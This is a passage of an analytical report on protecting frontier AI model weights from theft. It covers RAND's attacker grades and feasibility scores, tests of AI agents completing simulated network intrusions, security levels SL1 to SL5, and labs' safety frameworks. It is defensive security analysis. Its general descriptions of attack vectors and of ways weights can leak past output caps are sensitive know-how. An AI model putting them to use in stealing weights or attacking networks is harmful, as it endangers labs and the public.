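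RAND called the next category nontrivial access to data or networks. It covers wiretaps, reading the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off, and getting into networks with no outside connection. The best-known attack on such a network is Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged uranium centrifuges at an Iranian plant. It reached the plant's network, probably on a USB stick.

Seven vectors involve physical access, from planting a small device to sending in soldiers. A possible case at an AI lab emerged in October 2026, when US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in toilet paper in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. A court has not yet ruled on the charge.

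Supply chain attackers reach a company through another company it trusts. The thieves who stole customer data from the American retailer Target first broke into a heating and air conditioning contractor that had access to Target's network.

The last category, human intelligence, covers bribery, blackmail, getting an agent hired, putting pressure on the whole organisation, and access that the organisation approves. The case of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026, may belong here. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) reported that, according to the indictment, a Chinese AI start-up had offered him the job of chief technology officer.

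A theft would probably combine several of these routes. Lapsus$ could start with a phone call, but a thief would still have to find the weights and get terabytes of data out of the company.

### How feasible each route is

RAND asked its experts to estimate how likely each grade of operation would be to succeed with each attack vector. It showed them the provisional scores, asked for corrections, and then held workshops where they could argue in person. The table gives one vector from each category.

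| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding and using individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Deceiving staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Code flaws in the access control system | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Extra, less secure copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Existing flaws in machine learning software and hardware | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
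| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Services and equipment the target buys | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point raises that range by 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. RAND (2024) used the fifth row as an example when it announced the study. An amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and using a flaw in a company's machine learning systems, while a top state making its best effort has more than 80%.

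The scores estimate the chance that an attack succeeds against an average technology company with only widely available protections. Success means getting closer to the weights, even if several hard steps remain. The scores are therefore not the chances of stealing a frontier lab's weights, and such a lab ought to be better protected. Multiplying the scores along a chain of steps to get the chance of a complete theft would count some of the difficulties twice, because the experts were supposed to allow for whatever an attacker had to do first.

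Each score also covers a single operation. If ten groups each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 65%. But they would all be attacking the same company's defences, so they would tend to succeed or fail together.

The full table suggests that states differ from other attackers mainly in what they can do besides hacking. Nine vectors score 1 for every grade below OC4 (RAND counts eight in its text, but its table has nine). Six of the nine involve physical intrusion or human intelligence, such as getting past guards or placing an agent on the staff. A criminal gang already scores 4 or 5 on many forms of ordinary hacking. At OC5, 20 of the 38 vectors get the top score.

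### How far to trust the scores

The scores are rough averages of expert opinion. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND described the result as a conceptual "center of mass". Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Some of the 190 scores (five grades for each of 38 vectors) may therefore rest on only a few people's views.

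Experts disagreed on whether an attacker could work out a model's weights by studying its answers. Their opinions ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible, so the table's average scores of 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5 can be misread as shared, mild pessimism about the attacker's chances. Experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and the three weaker grades of attacker. They agreed least about states, and about physical, human and supply chain attacks, where a lab's own experience is least likely to help.

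RAND thought its scores were more likely to understate the danger than to overstate it. Experts can't rate techniques they have never heard of, and public evidence covers only the attacks that somebody noticed and disclosed. RAND also assumed that the attacking state was foreign. A lab would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government if that government was willing to use its powers at home.

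The scores are also old. They date from 2024, and RAND marked seven of the vectors as liable to change very rapidly: social engineering, password guessing and all five in the AI-specific category. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the method to algorithmic insights, they kept the five grades unchanged, but some of the ratings differed. Their experts thought even the weakest attackers could compromise a software supply chain, which the earlier table had given a 1. The attack may not have become easier, because the experts were considering a different asset and answered yes or no to each question, and the researchers then converted their answers to a five-point scale.

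A CISO can reasonably trust the order of the scores more than the numbers. An intelligence service is clearly more likely than a lone amateur to get an agent hired, but the evidence isn't precise enough to distinguish a 55% chance from a 65% one.

### When the attacker has AI agents

RAND defined its grades largely by people, skill and time, and AI agents can now replace some of each. RAND's later paper *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) reports a study of how much AI helped people below expert level with hacking exercises. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, commissioned the study. The participants mostly struggled even with AI, and any benefit was too small to be statistically significant.

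The researchers then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands by itself. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that the agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, using prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. The first study seems to have measured how well beginners could use a chatbot's advice, which they don't need to do when an agent runs the commands. The exercises were short and had known solutions, but an amateur in 2024 could not have bought that level of skill for $20.

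A real intrusion takes many steps, and an attacker who fails at one may get no further. AISI built The Last Ones to test whether AI models can complete a whole intrusion. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to complete control, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

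By AISI's next update in May, Mythos Preview had finished the simulation in six of ten attempts. In three of ten, it had also completed a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, which no model had done before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time for these abilities from eight months to 4.7.

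Attackers using AI get further when they spend more on computing. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rose steadily each time a model's computing budget was multiplied, with no sign of levelling off. But the sums are small. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights are public. At the GLM-5.2 price, RAND's entire budget for an amateur attacker would pay for about 20 runs. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, and neither finished the attack. But public models were only about seven months behind the best closed ones in this test, and nobody can ban an attacker from using them.

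The simulation is easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI notes that the attacker starts inside the network. The designers planted a chain of flaws, so there is always a way through. The network has no defenders or defensive tools, and a model loses nothing by setting off alarms, which a human intruder may spend weeks avoiding. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended companies, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

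An outside test of a later model suggests that good defences still matter. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that OpenAI's model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Astra was much better at breaking in than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but hardly better at evading detection, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%. AISI's simulation does not test evasion.

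Models have also got into real companies. They got into Hugging Face by themselves and into OpenAI under the direction of three Hacktron researchers. The researchers are professionals, so their success doesn't show that a beginner could have done the same. But a team of three is far closer in size to RAND's lone OC2 attacker than to a 100-person OC4 operation.

The need for expert labour also used to limit what governments could do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) gives the difficulty of assembling enough experts as one reason cyberattacks have rarely had the broad strategic effects people predicted. If AI agents can do some of that work, a country that runs 100 serious operations a year could run more, and might target a lab that was once too low a priority.

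RAND's definitions of its attacker grades can accommodate AI agents better than its names for them can. A lone criminal whose agents do the work of ten professionals over several months is running an OC3 operation, even though RAND's name for that grade refers to syndicates. RAND's scale also assumes that money, labour, skill and access all increase together. Agents provide labour and skill cheaply, but they can't provide legal cover, a tap on a phone network or decades of accumulated access. The 2024 scores for ordinary hacking are therefore probably too low for the weaker grades, while those for break-ins and bribery should have changed less. Social engineering is harder to place, because a model can write a convincing message to every employee but can't meet any of them in person.

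Defenders can use the same models. AISI spent two weeks using several of them to look for configuration errors, one of RAND's 38 attack vectors, in a test version of its own research platform. It found and fixed several real errors. A lab can search its own systems before an attacker does, with full access to the code, though it then has to fix what it finds.

### What the attackers want

Governments have the widest range of motives. A government might want a rival's best model for its own military or intelligence services, or the research behind it for its own companies. It could also sabotage a competitor's training run, or try to find out how far ahead the competitor is. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that stolen AI work was unusually quick to use. A thief can put stolen code to new uses "pretty rapidly", but someone who steals a chip design still has to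 manufacture the chip.

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argued that Chinese intelligence services were "very likely" targeting American labs. This is a reasonable inference from China's long record of stealing industrial secrets, but it is not evidence of a particular operation. The usual figures for the size of the threat also call for caution. RAND cites an FBI director who implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers, but he may have had reason to emphasize the threat, since he was speaking to the congressional committee that decides the FBI's budget.

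Criminals mostly want money. They could sell a stolen model, use it for fraud without refusals or monitoring, or threaten to publish it. But a frontier model is hard to move and needs expensive hardware to run, so a gang might prefer to encrypt the lab's servers or steal customer data, which it already knows how to turn into cash. Some would use only the lab's computing power, as the cryptocurrency miners who exploited Ray did.

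A competing company has the chips and engineers to use a stolen model, but it also has more to lose. If it sold access to a copy, the owner might recognise the model's behaviour and sue. Research insights are safer to steal because the company can build them into its own models, where outsiders would struggle to prove the theft. It can also query the other lab's model through the public service and train on the answers.

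### What is known about attempts

Very few publicly known incidents have been attempts to steal frontier weights. The hacker who got into OpenAI in 2023 read messages about GPT-4, Ding took documents about Google's AI technology, and the recorder at OpenAI would have picked up conversations. Weights for Meta and Mistral models did leak, but apparently through people the companies had given copies to.

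On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had found OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, two people familiar with the matter placed both labs at or just below SL3, the defence level RAND meant for OC3 attackers. Reuters could not verify the report. The report covered how well the labs could resist an attack and did not say that one had succeeded. OpenAI claimed to be among the most targeted organisations but did not say how many attempts it had faced or what the attackers were after.

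This silence is weak evidence that the weights are safe. A lab whose weights were stolen would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and might not know about the theft. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND noted that most intruders of this kind stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them, so a lab could still be unaware of a theft in 2024.

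## Choosing which attackers to defend against

A lab can't wait for proof of a theft before it decides how much protection its weights need, and it doesn't have the resources to guard every model against every attacker. It has to choose the strongest attacker it intends to keep away from a particular model. A lab that only wants to stop criminals can buy most of what it needs. To stop the best intelligence services, a lab may have to construct new buildings and persuade chip makers to change their designs, and its researchers will probably work more slowly.

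### Five levels of defence

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) pairs each of its five grades of attacker (OC1 to OC5) with a security level (SL1 to SL5). A system at SL3, for example, would probably stop attackers at OC3 or below. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multifactor login, regular software updates, access logs, limited permissions |
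| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Weights only on servers, tracking of copies, hardware security keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, approval by more than one person, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
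| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top cyber powers (OC5) | A fully isolated network for weights that aren't serving customers, supervision of everyone near them, eight independent layers |

SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good security practice. A company gets much of SL1 by using modern products and a cloud provider's data centres. RAND advised against building security tools in-house at this stage, because they are more likely to add flaws than to remove them. SL2 applies similar measures to every part of the company. It doesn't cover insiders, though RAND considered them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

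At SL3, the lab has to assume that the attacker already has an unexpected advantage, such as a job at the company or a zero-day. It therefore cuts the number of people and programs that can reach the weights and adds a second layer of security in case the first one fails.

At SL4, the lab no longer relies on software alone to protect the most critical points, because a state may have many zero-days. The security team also gains the power to refuse when other departments want to compromise on security. That would be a big change at OpenAI if its employees are right that the company put release dates ahead of security.

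SL5 offers less assurance against its attackers than the lower levels do against theirs. RAND defines the lower levels as systems that can "likely thwart" the attackers in question, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. In 2024, RAND judged that even this was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

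A lab can't make up for weakness in one area by spending more on another. A lab with SL4 network security but SL2 staff vetting is still exposed to insiders, because an attacker could bribe an engineer who can copy the weights.

RAND gave each level a goal, which is the attacker the system should stop, and a benchmark, which is a list of measures that experts thought were the minimum for stopping that attacker. RAND warned that the benchmarks were not a complete standard, so two labs can aim for the same level and do quite different things.

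The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, and disagreed over details at SL3. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about what would work. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's benchmarks for the top two levels are a compromise between these views, so a lab that met all of them might still be unable to seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

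### Turning the levels into standards

Since 2024, two groups have tried to turn RAND's levels into requirements a security team can work through. Both started from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Many of its controls are short requirements with blanks for the organisation to fill in. One requires two people to authorise certain actions, chosen by the organisation. A standard for AI labs can specify that these include operations on the weights of a lab's most dangerous models. Security teams and auditors already know the catalogue, so a standard built on it is easier to adopt.

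RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) adapts 262 controls to protect weights from organised cybercrime and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND rated as highly feasible. The 2024 list had 38 vectors, including a military takeover of the building, which few criminal groups are likely to attempt.

RAND designed the framework so that a lab could implement it in stages within six to 12 months, though a lab with messy systems might take longer. If that estimate is about right, and Daily Sabah's report that OpenAI and Anthropic are already near SL3 is correct, both could close any remaining gap within a year.

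SL5 would take much longer. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, brings together security staff from frontier labs, government specialists and data centre operators. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first draft with 43 controls in ten families. It covers the facilities, hardware and workforce that a lab would have to plan years ahead to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft leaves out most of the measures that existing high-security standards already require, so its low number of controls doesn't make it less demanding than RAND's SL3 framework.

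Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) thank Anthropic's Jason Clinton and OpenAI's Dane Stuckey for contributing to their draft, but note that neither man necessarily endorses all of it. Their design puts model development on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights sit in enclaves within that network, and each enclave must fit inside one building. The rooms have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Nobody may be in a room alone. Researchers can try out new code elsewhere on the network, but only tested and signed code may run next to the weights.

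Each enclave has a limit on how much data can leave it over the network, and anything above that limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. One idea, which they call speculative, is to carry updates between the sites once a day.

They also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect training data that a capable attacker has poisoned. A lab could therefore build everything in the draft by 2028 and still have weaknesses that a state might exploit.

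### What the companies have promised

The leading labs have policies that tie a model's protection to its abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls such promises if-then commitments, meaning that if a model gains a dangerous ability, stricter safeguards should follow. The policies differ on how much protection against theft each ability calls for.

The most specific of them is Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, which attaches a security level to each dangerous ability.

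| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's reason for not going higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help attackers with few or moderate resources to cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | The attackers it would help most are unlikely to be capable of an OC3 theft |
| Help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add severe harm | 2+ | Automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage, and more security would cost innovation |
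| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | The harm would come more slowly, and society could defend itself |
| Speed up AI development substantially | 3 | The speed-up would come from whole systems of models and workflows, so the weights alone matter less |
| Fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 | None given; Google accepts that the security may cost a lot of innovation |

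Google created Level 2+ by adding measures such as background checks and a dedicated insider risk team to SL2, to defend against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google uses RAND's levels as goals but doesn't commit to the measures RAND lists. It describes its recommendations as minimums for the whole industry and says its own security may often exceed them.

Google's reasoning about weapons doesn't account for the possibility that one group steals a model and another uses it. A capable gang could steal the weights and publish them, and an attacker with few resources could then download a copy. Google acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging, but it justifies stopping at 2+ by considering only what the eventual users could steal themselves.

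Google also allows itself to use a lower security level than it recommends if it judges that level adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every lab accepted that reason, each could justify weak security by pointing to the others. Google can also publish the weights if it decides that the benefits outweigh the risks. The framework doesn't recommend SL5 for any ability.

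OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. It also requires safeguards during the development of a model that reaches Critical, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee.

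The second threshold matters more for theft, because a thief can take a model that the lab never intended to release. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an AI Lab Watch blog post on the framework's second version, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model. A High rating did trigger security controls. The post also calls for OpenAI to say which attackers it plans to withstand and which it doesn't, as Anthropic's policy had done, and to plan for at least the option of SL5.

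OpenAI has since run into this problem. In May 2026, it published a separate document explaining how it meets new legal requirements, which said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In August, when Astra may have reached the Critical threshold, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

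Anthropic used to make the firmest promise of the three. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, has separate chapters on recommendations for the whole industry and on the company's own Frontier Safety Roadmap. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Otherwise Anthropic might fall behind, which it believes would be bad for safety. GovAI gives protection at one of RAND's security levels as an example of such a commitment.

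Google similarly argues that its recommended levels would be of limited use to society unless the whole field applied them. This is convincing when several labs have equally capable models, because a thief can steal from the one with the worst security. It is much less convincing when one lab's model is well ahead, because a thief can't get an equally capable model elsewhere. Protecting that model helps even if no rival does the same.

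Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, concludes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that governments will have to step in. He argues that a company bears only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises its model. For instance, a hidden weakness that a foreign state planted for use in wartime wouldn't affect the company's profits in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security also puts itself at a disadvantage if its competitors don't.

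Nevo criticized Google for planning, under its earlier policy, only SL2 security for a model that could help someone cause mass casualties. He also criticized OpenAI for not committing to any concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. Google has since moved to SL2+, which comes closer to covering insiders and criminals but is still not meant to stop states.

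### How soon a model will need protection from states

The people who want labs to start building SL5 security now think some model will need it within a few years, and that a lab that waits until then to start will be too late. Nobody in this debate thinks every model needs SL5.

Thiergart and colleagues expect the need to arise when a lab comes close to fully automating its AI research. A state that stole such a model could use it to build better ones, and much of the model's value would come from its research inside the lab and less from paying customers. They note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and they quote Anthropic's chief executive as saying that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor on its own.

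Secure buildings and new chip security features take years to plan and build, and a lab has to request the chip features while the manufacturer is still designing the chip. The Security Level 5 Taskforce says on its page that, on the default path, labs will probably not reach SL5 before AI research is automated. It wants labs to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, which is possible only if the buildings and chips already exist.

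Nevo makes the same argument for the United States as a whole. He writes that if national security depended on protecting these models tomorrow, the country would still be years away from being able to do it. He proposes a two- to three-year government programme to develop the tools without requiring anyone to use them yet. He thinks having the option does not by itself slow AI progress.

This argument works well for research and design, which are fairly cheap and useful to many labs, but less well for a full-size SL5 data centre, which Nevo expects to cost tens of billions of dollars whether or not anyone ends up needing it. He suggests starting with small pilot facilities that can run finished models but not train them from scratch. In an emergency, a developer could also move a model there if it proved more dangerous than expected.

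However, if a lab trains a model at SL3 and makes an emergency move to an SL5 building six months later, anyone who stole a copy in the meantime still has it. A lab that expects a model to need SL5 should therefore have that protection in place before training produces capable checkpoints, which means deciding before it can test what the model can do.

The case for waiting is that many dangers may not last long enough to justify this much security. Google thinks society can adapt to models that help with cyberattacks. Models that anyone can download may also catch up quickly, since they were only about seven months behind in AISI's simulated attack. A lab could spend years constructing a building to protect an ability that becomes public within a year. But the lab could use the same building for the next model, and a seven-month delay might matter a great deal if defenders needed that time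 to fix their systems.

The dispute therefore depends on which ability people have in mind. For cyberattacks, a delay of a few months may justify SL3 but not much more. Automated AI research is the strongest case for SL5, because a thief with enough computing power could use a stolen model to get further ahead before others catch up. Google also treats it as the most serious case but recommends only SL4.

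### What security costs in speed

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, set out the case against trying to defend against capable states, then explained why he disagreed. He used "security doomers" to mean people who think that labs can't protect their systems from these states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worth the effort.

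Some of the slowdown comes from restricting access to the weights and dividing research into compartments, which leaves fewer people to work on each problem. Security rules can also drive employees away. Brundage says they get annoyed when asked to use a company phone, let alone leave their electronics outside the office. Researchers who find the rules too irritating can join a nearby competitor.

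Some of the usual methods of high-security organisations would also do damage to a lab that time wouldn't repair. American labs depend on many researchers who aren't US citizens, so requiring everyone to hold a government security clearance would exclude people the labs need. Losing those researchers might end the country's lead in AI, which the requirement was meant to protect.

Brundage thought that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. How long a company could keep such a lead depends on how much security measures slow it down. A lab working 10% more slowly loses about five weeks of progress a year, so it would take more than two years to lose a three-month lead. A 50% slowdown would erase that lead in six months. Brundage considered a 50% slowdown untenable for a company but thought most individual measures would slow it far less.

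Opponents of strict security worry mainly that a less careful rival will overtake the lab through its own work, while supporters worry that a rival will steal the model, which can wipe out the lab's whole lead in a day. A lab that fears careless domestic competitors more than foreign spies will tolerate much less delay from security measures. That could be a mistake, since a foreign state with a stolen frontier model may take less care than any domestic competitor.

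Nobody has reliable figures for the delay. Google says repeatedly that higher security slows innovation but doesn't estimate by how much. The experts RAND interviewed gave widely different estimates of how much the measures at SL4 and SL5 would cost and how much they would help. They disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture.

They disagreed, for example, about how many people should have authorized access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Supporters thought this limit would prevent theft with little effect on legitimate work, but others thought it would be ineffective and severely harm that work.

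Better engineering might settle part of this dispute. RAND thought that interfaces designed to make the weights hard to copy could greatly reduce the loss of productivity. People who study a model's internal workings or change how it learns would still lose more productivity than others, because they need closer access to the weights.

Brundage's answer to the doomers relies on this kind of engineering. Like RAND in 2024, he would focus on protecting the weights, and he accepts that a lab will probably fail to keep many of its research secrets. He thinks labs could put the weights in something like a deep vault that still lets ordinary requests and answers through.

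He also argues that the labs don't each have to pay for the vault. Governments and philanthropists could fund two projects that would help all of them:

- confidential computing that works for models of production size, with serious attempts to break it before anyone relies on it
- free, well-documented software that lets employees query and retrain a model without being able to take it

Companies would still have to adapt these tools to their own systems, but they wouldn't each have to invent everything. Brundage compares them to single sign-on, which lets people use one login for many services and made companies more secure while saving employees time. Single sign-on is a fair example of security that doesn't slow people down, but it may be a poor guide to SL5. Shared research can make chips and software cheaper, but it can't do much about the time people lose to escorts, locked rooms and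 rules that stop colleagues from talking to each other. The labs might also need to share details of their defences that they would rather keep secret.

His approach seems most promising for SL3 and SL4, where much of the work involves better interfaces and hardware. It would also weaken the race argument, because a lab has less reason to wait for its rivals when protection is cheap. But someone has to fund the research before labs can know how cheap protection will be.

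### Whether a public model can reach SL5

A model that serves the public has to accept input from strangers and send output back to them. In 2024, RAND didn't think off-the-shelf products and standard methods could protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Its SL5 benchmark therefore keeps weights on a completely isolated network "except for production use", meaning when they are serving customers. RAND called for more research on how to meet the benchmark's requirements during production use, and suggested developing specialised hardware with a narrow interface for running models.

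In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues describe an isolated network for developing and training models and for using them inside the lab. This fits their expectation that the most valuable models will do AI research for their owners. The design doesn't give a company a way to sell access to the same model at the same level of security.

Brundage is more optimistic about combining security with wide use. He points to the organisations that vouch for websites' identities, which routinely protect their private keys even though a stolen key could be worth billions of dollars and billions of people rely on them. Many people can therefore benefit from a secret without having access to it. But a key is tiny and performs one simple operation, so its owner can lock it inside a small device. A frontier model needs a large cluster of chips and complicated software, and its answers can be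 long and varied, so an attacker has many more places to look for a flaw.

Nevo wrote that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states. His proposed pilot facilities would run models for government clients, whose numbers and needs are easier to control than the public's. The pilots might show whether SL5 can work for a model with outside users, but they wouldn't prove that it can work for one with hundreds of millions of users.

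In the meantime, a lab could keep its most capable model on an isolated network and sell access to a weaker one. It would give up revenue from the stronger model, and its researchers would have to put up with the network's restrictions. If it later released the stronger model, it would have to copy the weights to public-facing servers, and the model would then be only as secure as those servers.

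## Controls on the weights themselves

A thief could try to steal a model's weights at any point before they reach a public-facing server. The training cluster saves them as checkpoints, researchers test and retrain the model for weeks or months, and engineers copy the finished version to the machines that answer users. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte.

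### Few copies, in known places

Researchers who want to try an idea on a recent checkpoint usually copy the checkpoint to whichever machine is free. After a few months, the lab no longer knows how many copies it has, and an intruder only needs to find the least protected one.

At SL2, RAND allows untracked copies inside the company network if the lab either blocks copies that break its storage rules or regularly searches for them. At SL3, the weights stay in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and production, and employees can't make another copy. The machines that hold the weights or their encryption keys don't run less secure software or serve other organisations, which rules out the shared servers that cloud providers usually rent out.

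Keeping weights in a central store is less convenient for researchers, because the idle chips may be in one place and the checkpoint in another. The control can also fail without anyone noticing. A server that crashes may save the contents of its memory, including the weights, to an ordinary disk. If an engineer makes a smaller version of the model that is cheaper to run, that file is also worth stealing. The central store is also a more valuable target than any of the scattered copies it replaced.

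### Using a model without reading its file

If a lab gives most employees access only to a model's answers, an intruder who takes over one of their accounts can query the model but can't download it. RAND suggests three ways of working at Security Level 3 (SL3).

| Way of working | What a researcher can do | How the weights could still get out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed functions | Send text and get answers, or do some kinds of retraining | Someone calls a badly chosen function many times |
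| Any code, with capped output | Run any experiment on a server that holds the weights | Several people pool their allowances over months |
| Isolated network | Read and change the weights freely | Someone carries out a storage device |

Reviewers need to consider how an engineer could misuse each function to extract the weights. If a function returns one weight per call, an engineer can copy a trillion-weight model by calling it a trillion times. A function that lets engineers write their own formula for scoring the model is also unsafe, because they can use the scores to extract the weights.

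Capping output gives researchers more freedom. In one of RAND's examples, the server returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour, so copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. In another, each approved researcher can take a gigabyte a month, with a limit of 50 accounts. One researcher would need 83 years to copy the model, but all 50 accounts together could copy 60% of it in a year and the whole model in 20 months. RAND suggests keeping the total below about 1%, so a lab has to cap the combined output as well as each researcher's share.

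An attacker who relies on the internet cannot reach an isolated network. Researchers have to go to a particular room, leave their devices outside and do without online tools. This protection depends on people being unable to carry much out in their heads or on paper, and on guards finding hidden electronics. New code and software updates still have to come in, and an attack can come in with them, as Stuxnet showed.

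Many popular tools for studying a model's internal workings and finding bugs read the full weights, so a lab has to rewrite them or send their users to the isolated room. RAND would allow 100 people to run arbitrary code with capped output, 50 to use the isolated network and 20 to make copies.

### A second person's approval

Some people have to copy the whole weights file, for instance to set up a new data centre. RAND's SL3 requires several people to approve each copy, including a senior executive such as the CISO. At least two people must also approve any change to sensitive code, because an attacker who can rewrite the software protecting the weights could copy them without approval.

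Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system of this kind. An employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason. A second person has to approve the request when it is made, and the permission expires automatically. A thief who steals one employee's credentials, or bribes one engineer, still needs the second person's approval.

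Requiring a second person's approval makes the employee wait, and the lab needs someone available to approve urgent requests at night. If requests are frequent and nearly always legitimate, the second person may stop reading them. Two colleagues can also conspire, or one attacker can deceive both. Emergency shortcuts are another weakness, and RAND warns against any feature that lets someone force a change through or reach the files directly. Anthropic reduces the reviewers' workload by using Claude to help check routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files.

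### Encryption and its keys

Encryption makes the weights file unreadable without the right key. A lab encrypts the weights at rest (on disk) and in transit (between machines), so a thief who steals a disk, taps a cable or finds a forgotten backup gets nothing useful. A 256-bit key, which RAND requires from SL2 upward, is too long to guess. Modern hardware encrypts quickly, so researchers barely notice the slowdown.

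The attacker will therefore go after the key, or after a machine that is allowed to use it. A key management system keeps keys in a separate, heavily guarded service, releases them only to people and programs that can prove their identity, and records each request. If a thief has taken an encrypted copy but not the key, the lab can destroy the key and make that copy permanently useless. Destroying the key doesn't help once the thief has decrypted the file.

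Recovery procedures are a common weak point, because an attacker can pretend to be an employee who has lost access. Under RAND's recommendations for SL5, there would be no way to recover a lost key, so the lab could lose that copy of the model through a mistake. The December 2026 warning about encryption also applies to weights in transit, since a spy may be recording the transfer.

Ordinary encryption does not protect the weights while the model is running, because the chips need them decrypted to do the calculations. An intruder who controls the server during that time can copy them from memory.

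### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while they are in use. The chip is made with a secret key inside it. When a server starts, the chip takes a digital fingerprint of the software it is about to run and signs the result with this key, a process called attestation. The key management system compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs and releases the key that decrypts the weights only if it finds a match. The weights are then readable only inside the protected part of the hardware. The machine's administrators, the cloud company's staff and an intruder who has taken over the rest of the server see only encrypted data.

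RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights, but they thought it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. Like Google's verified builds, it suits a public service better than research, and engineers can't simply look inside the running program to find a bug.

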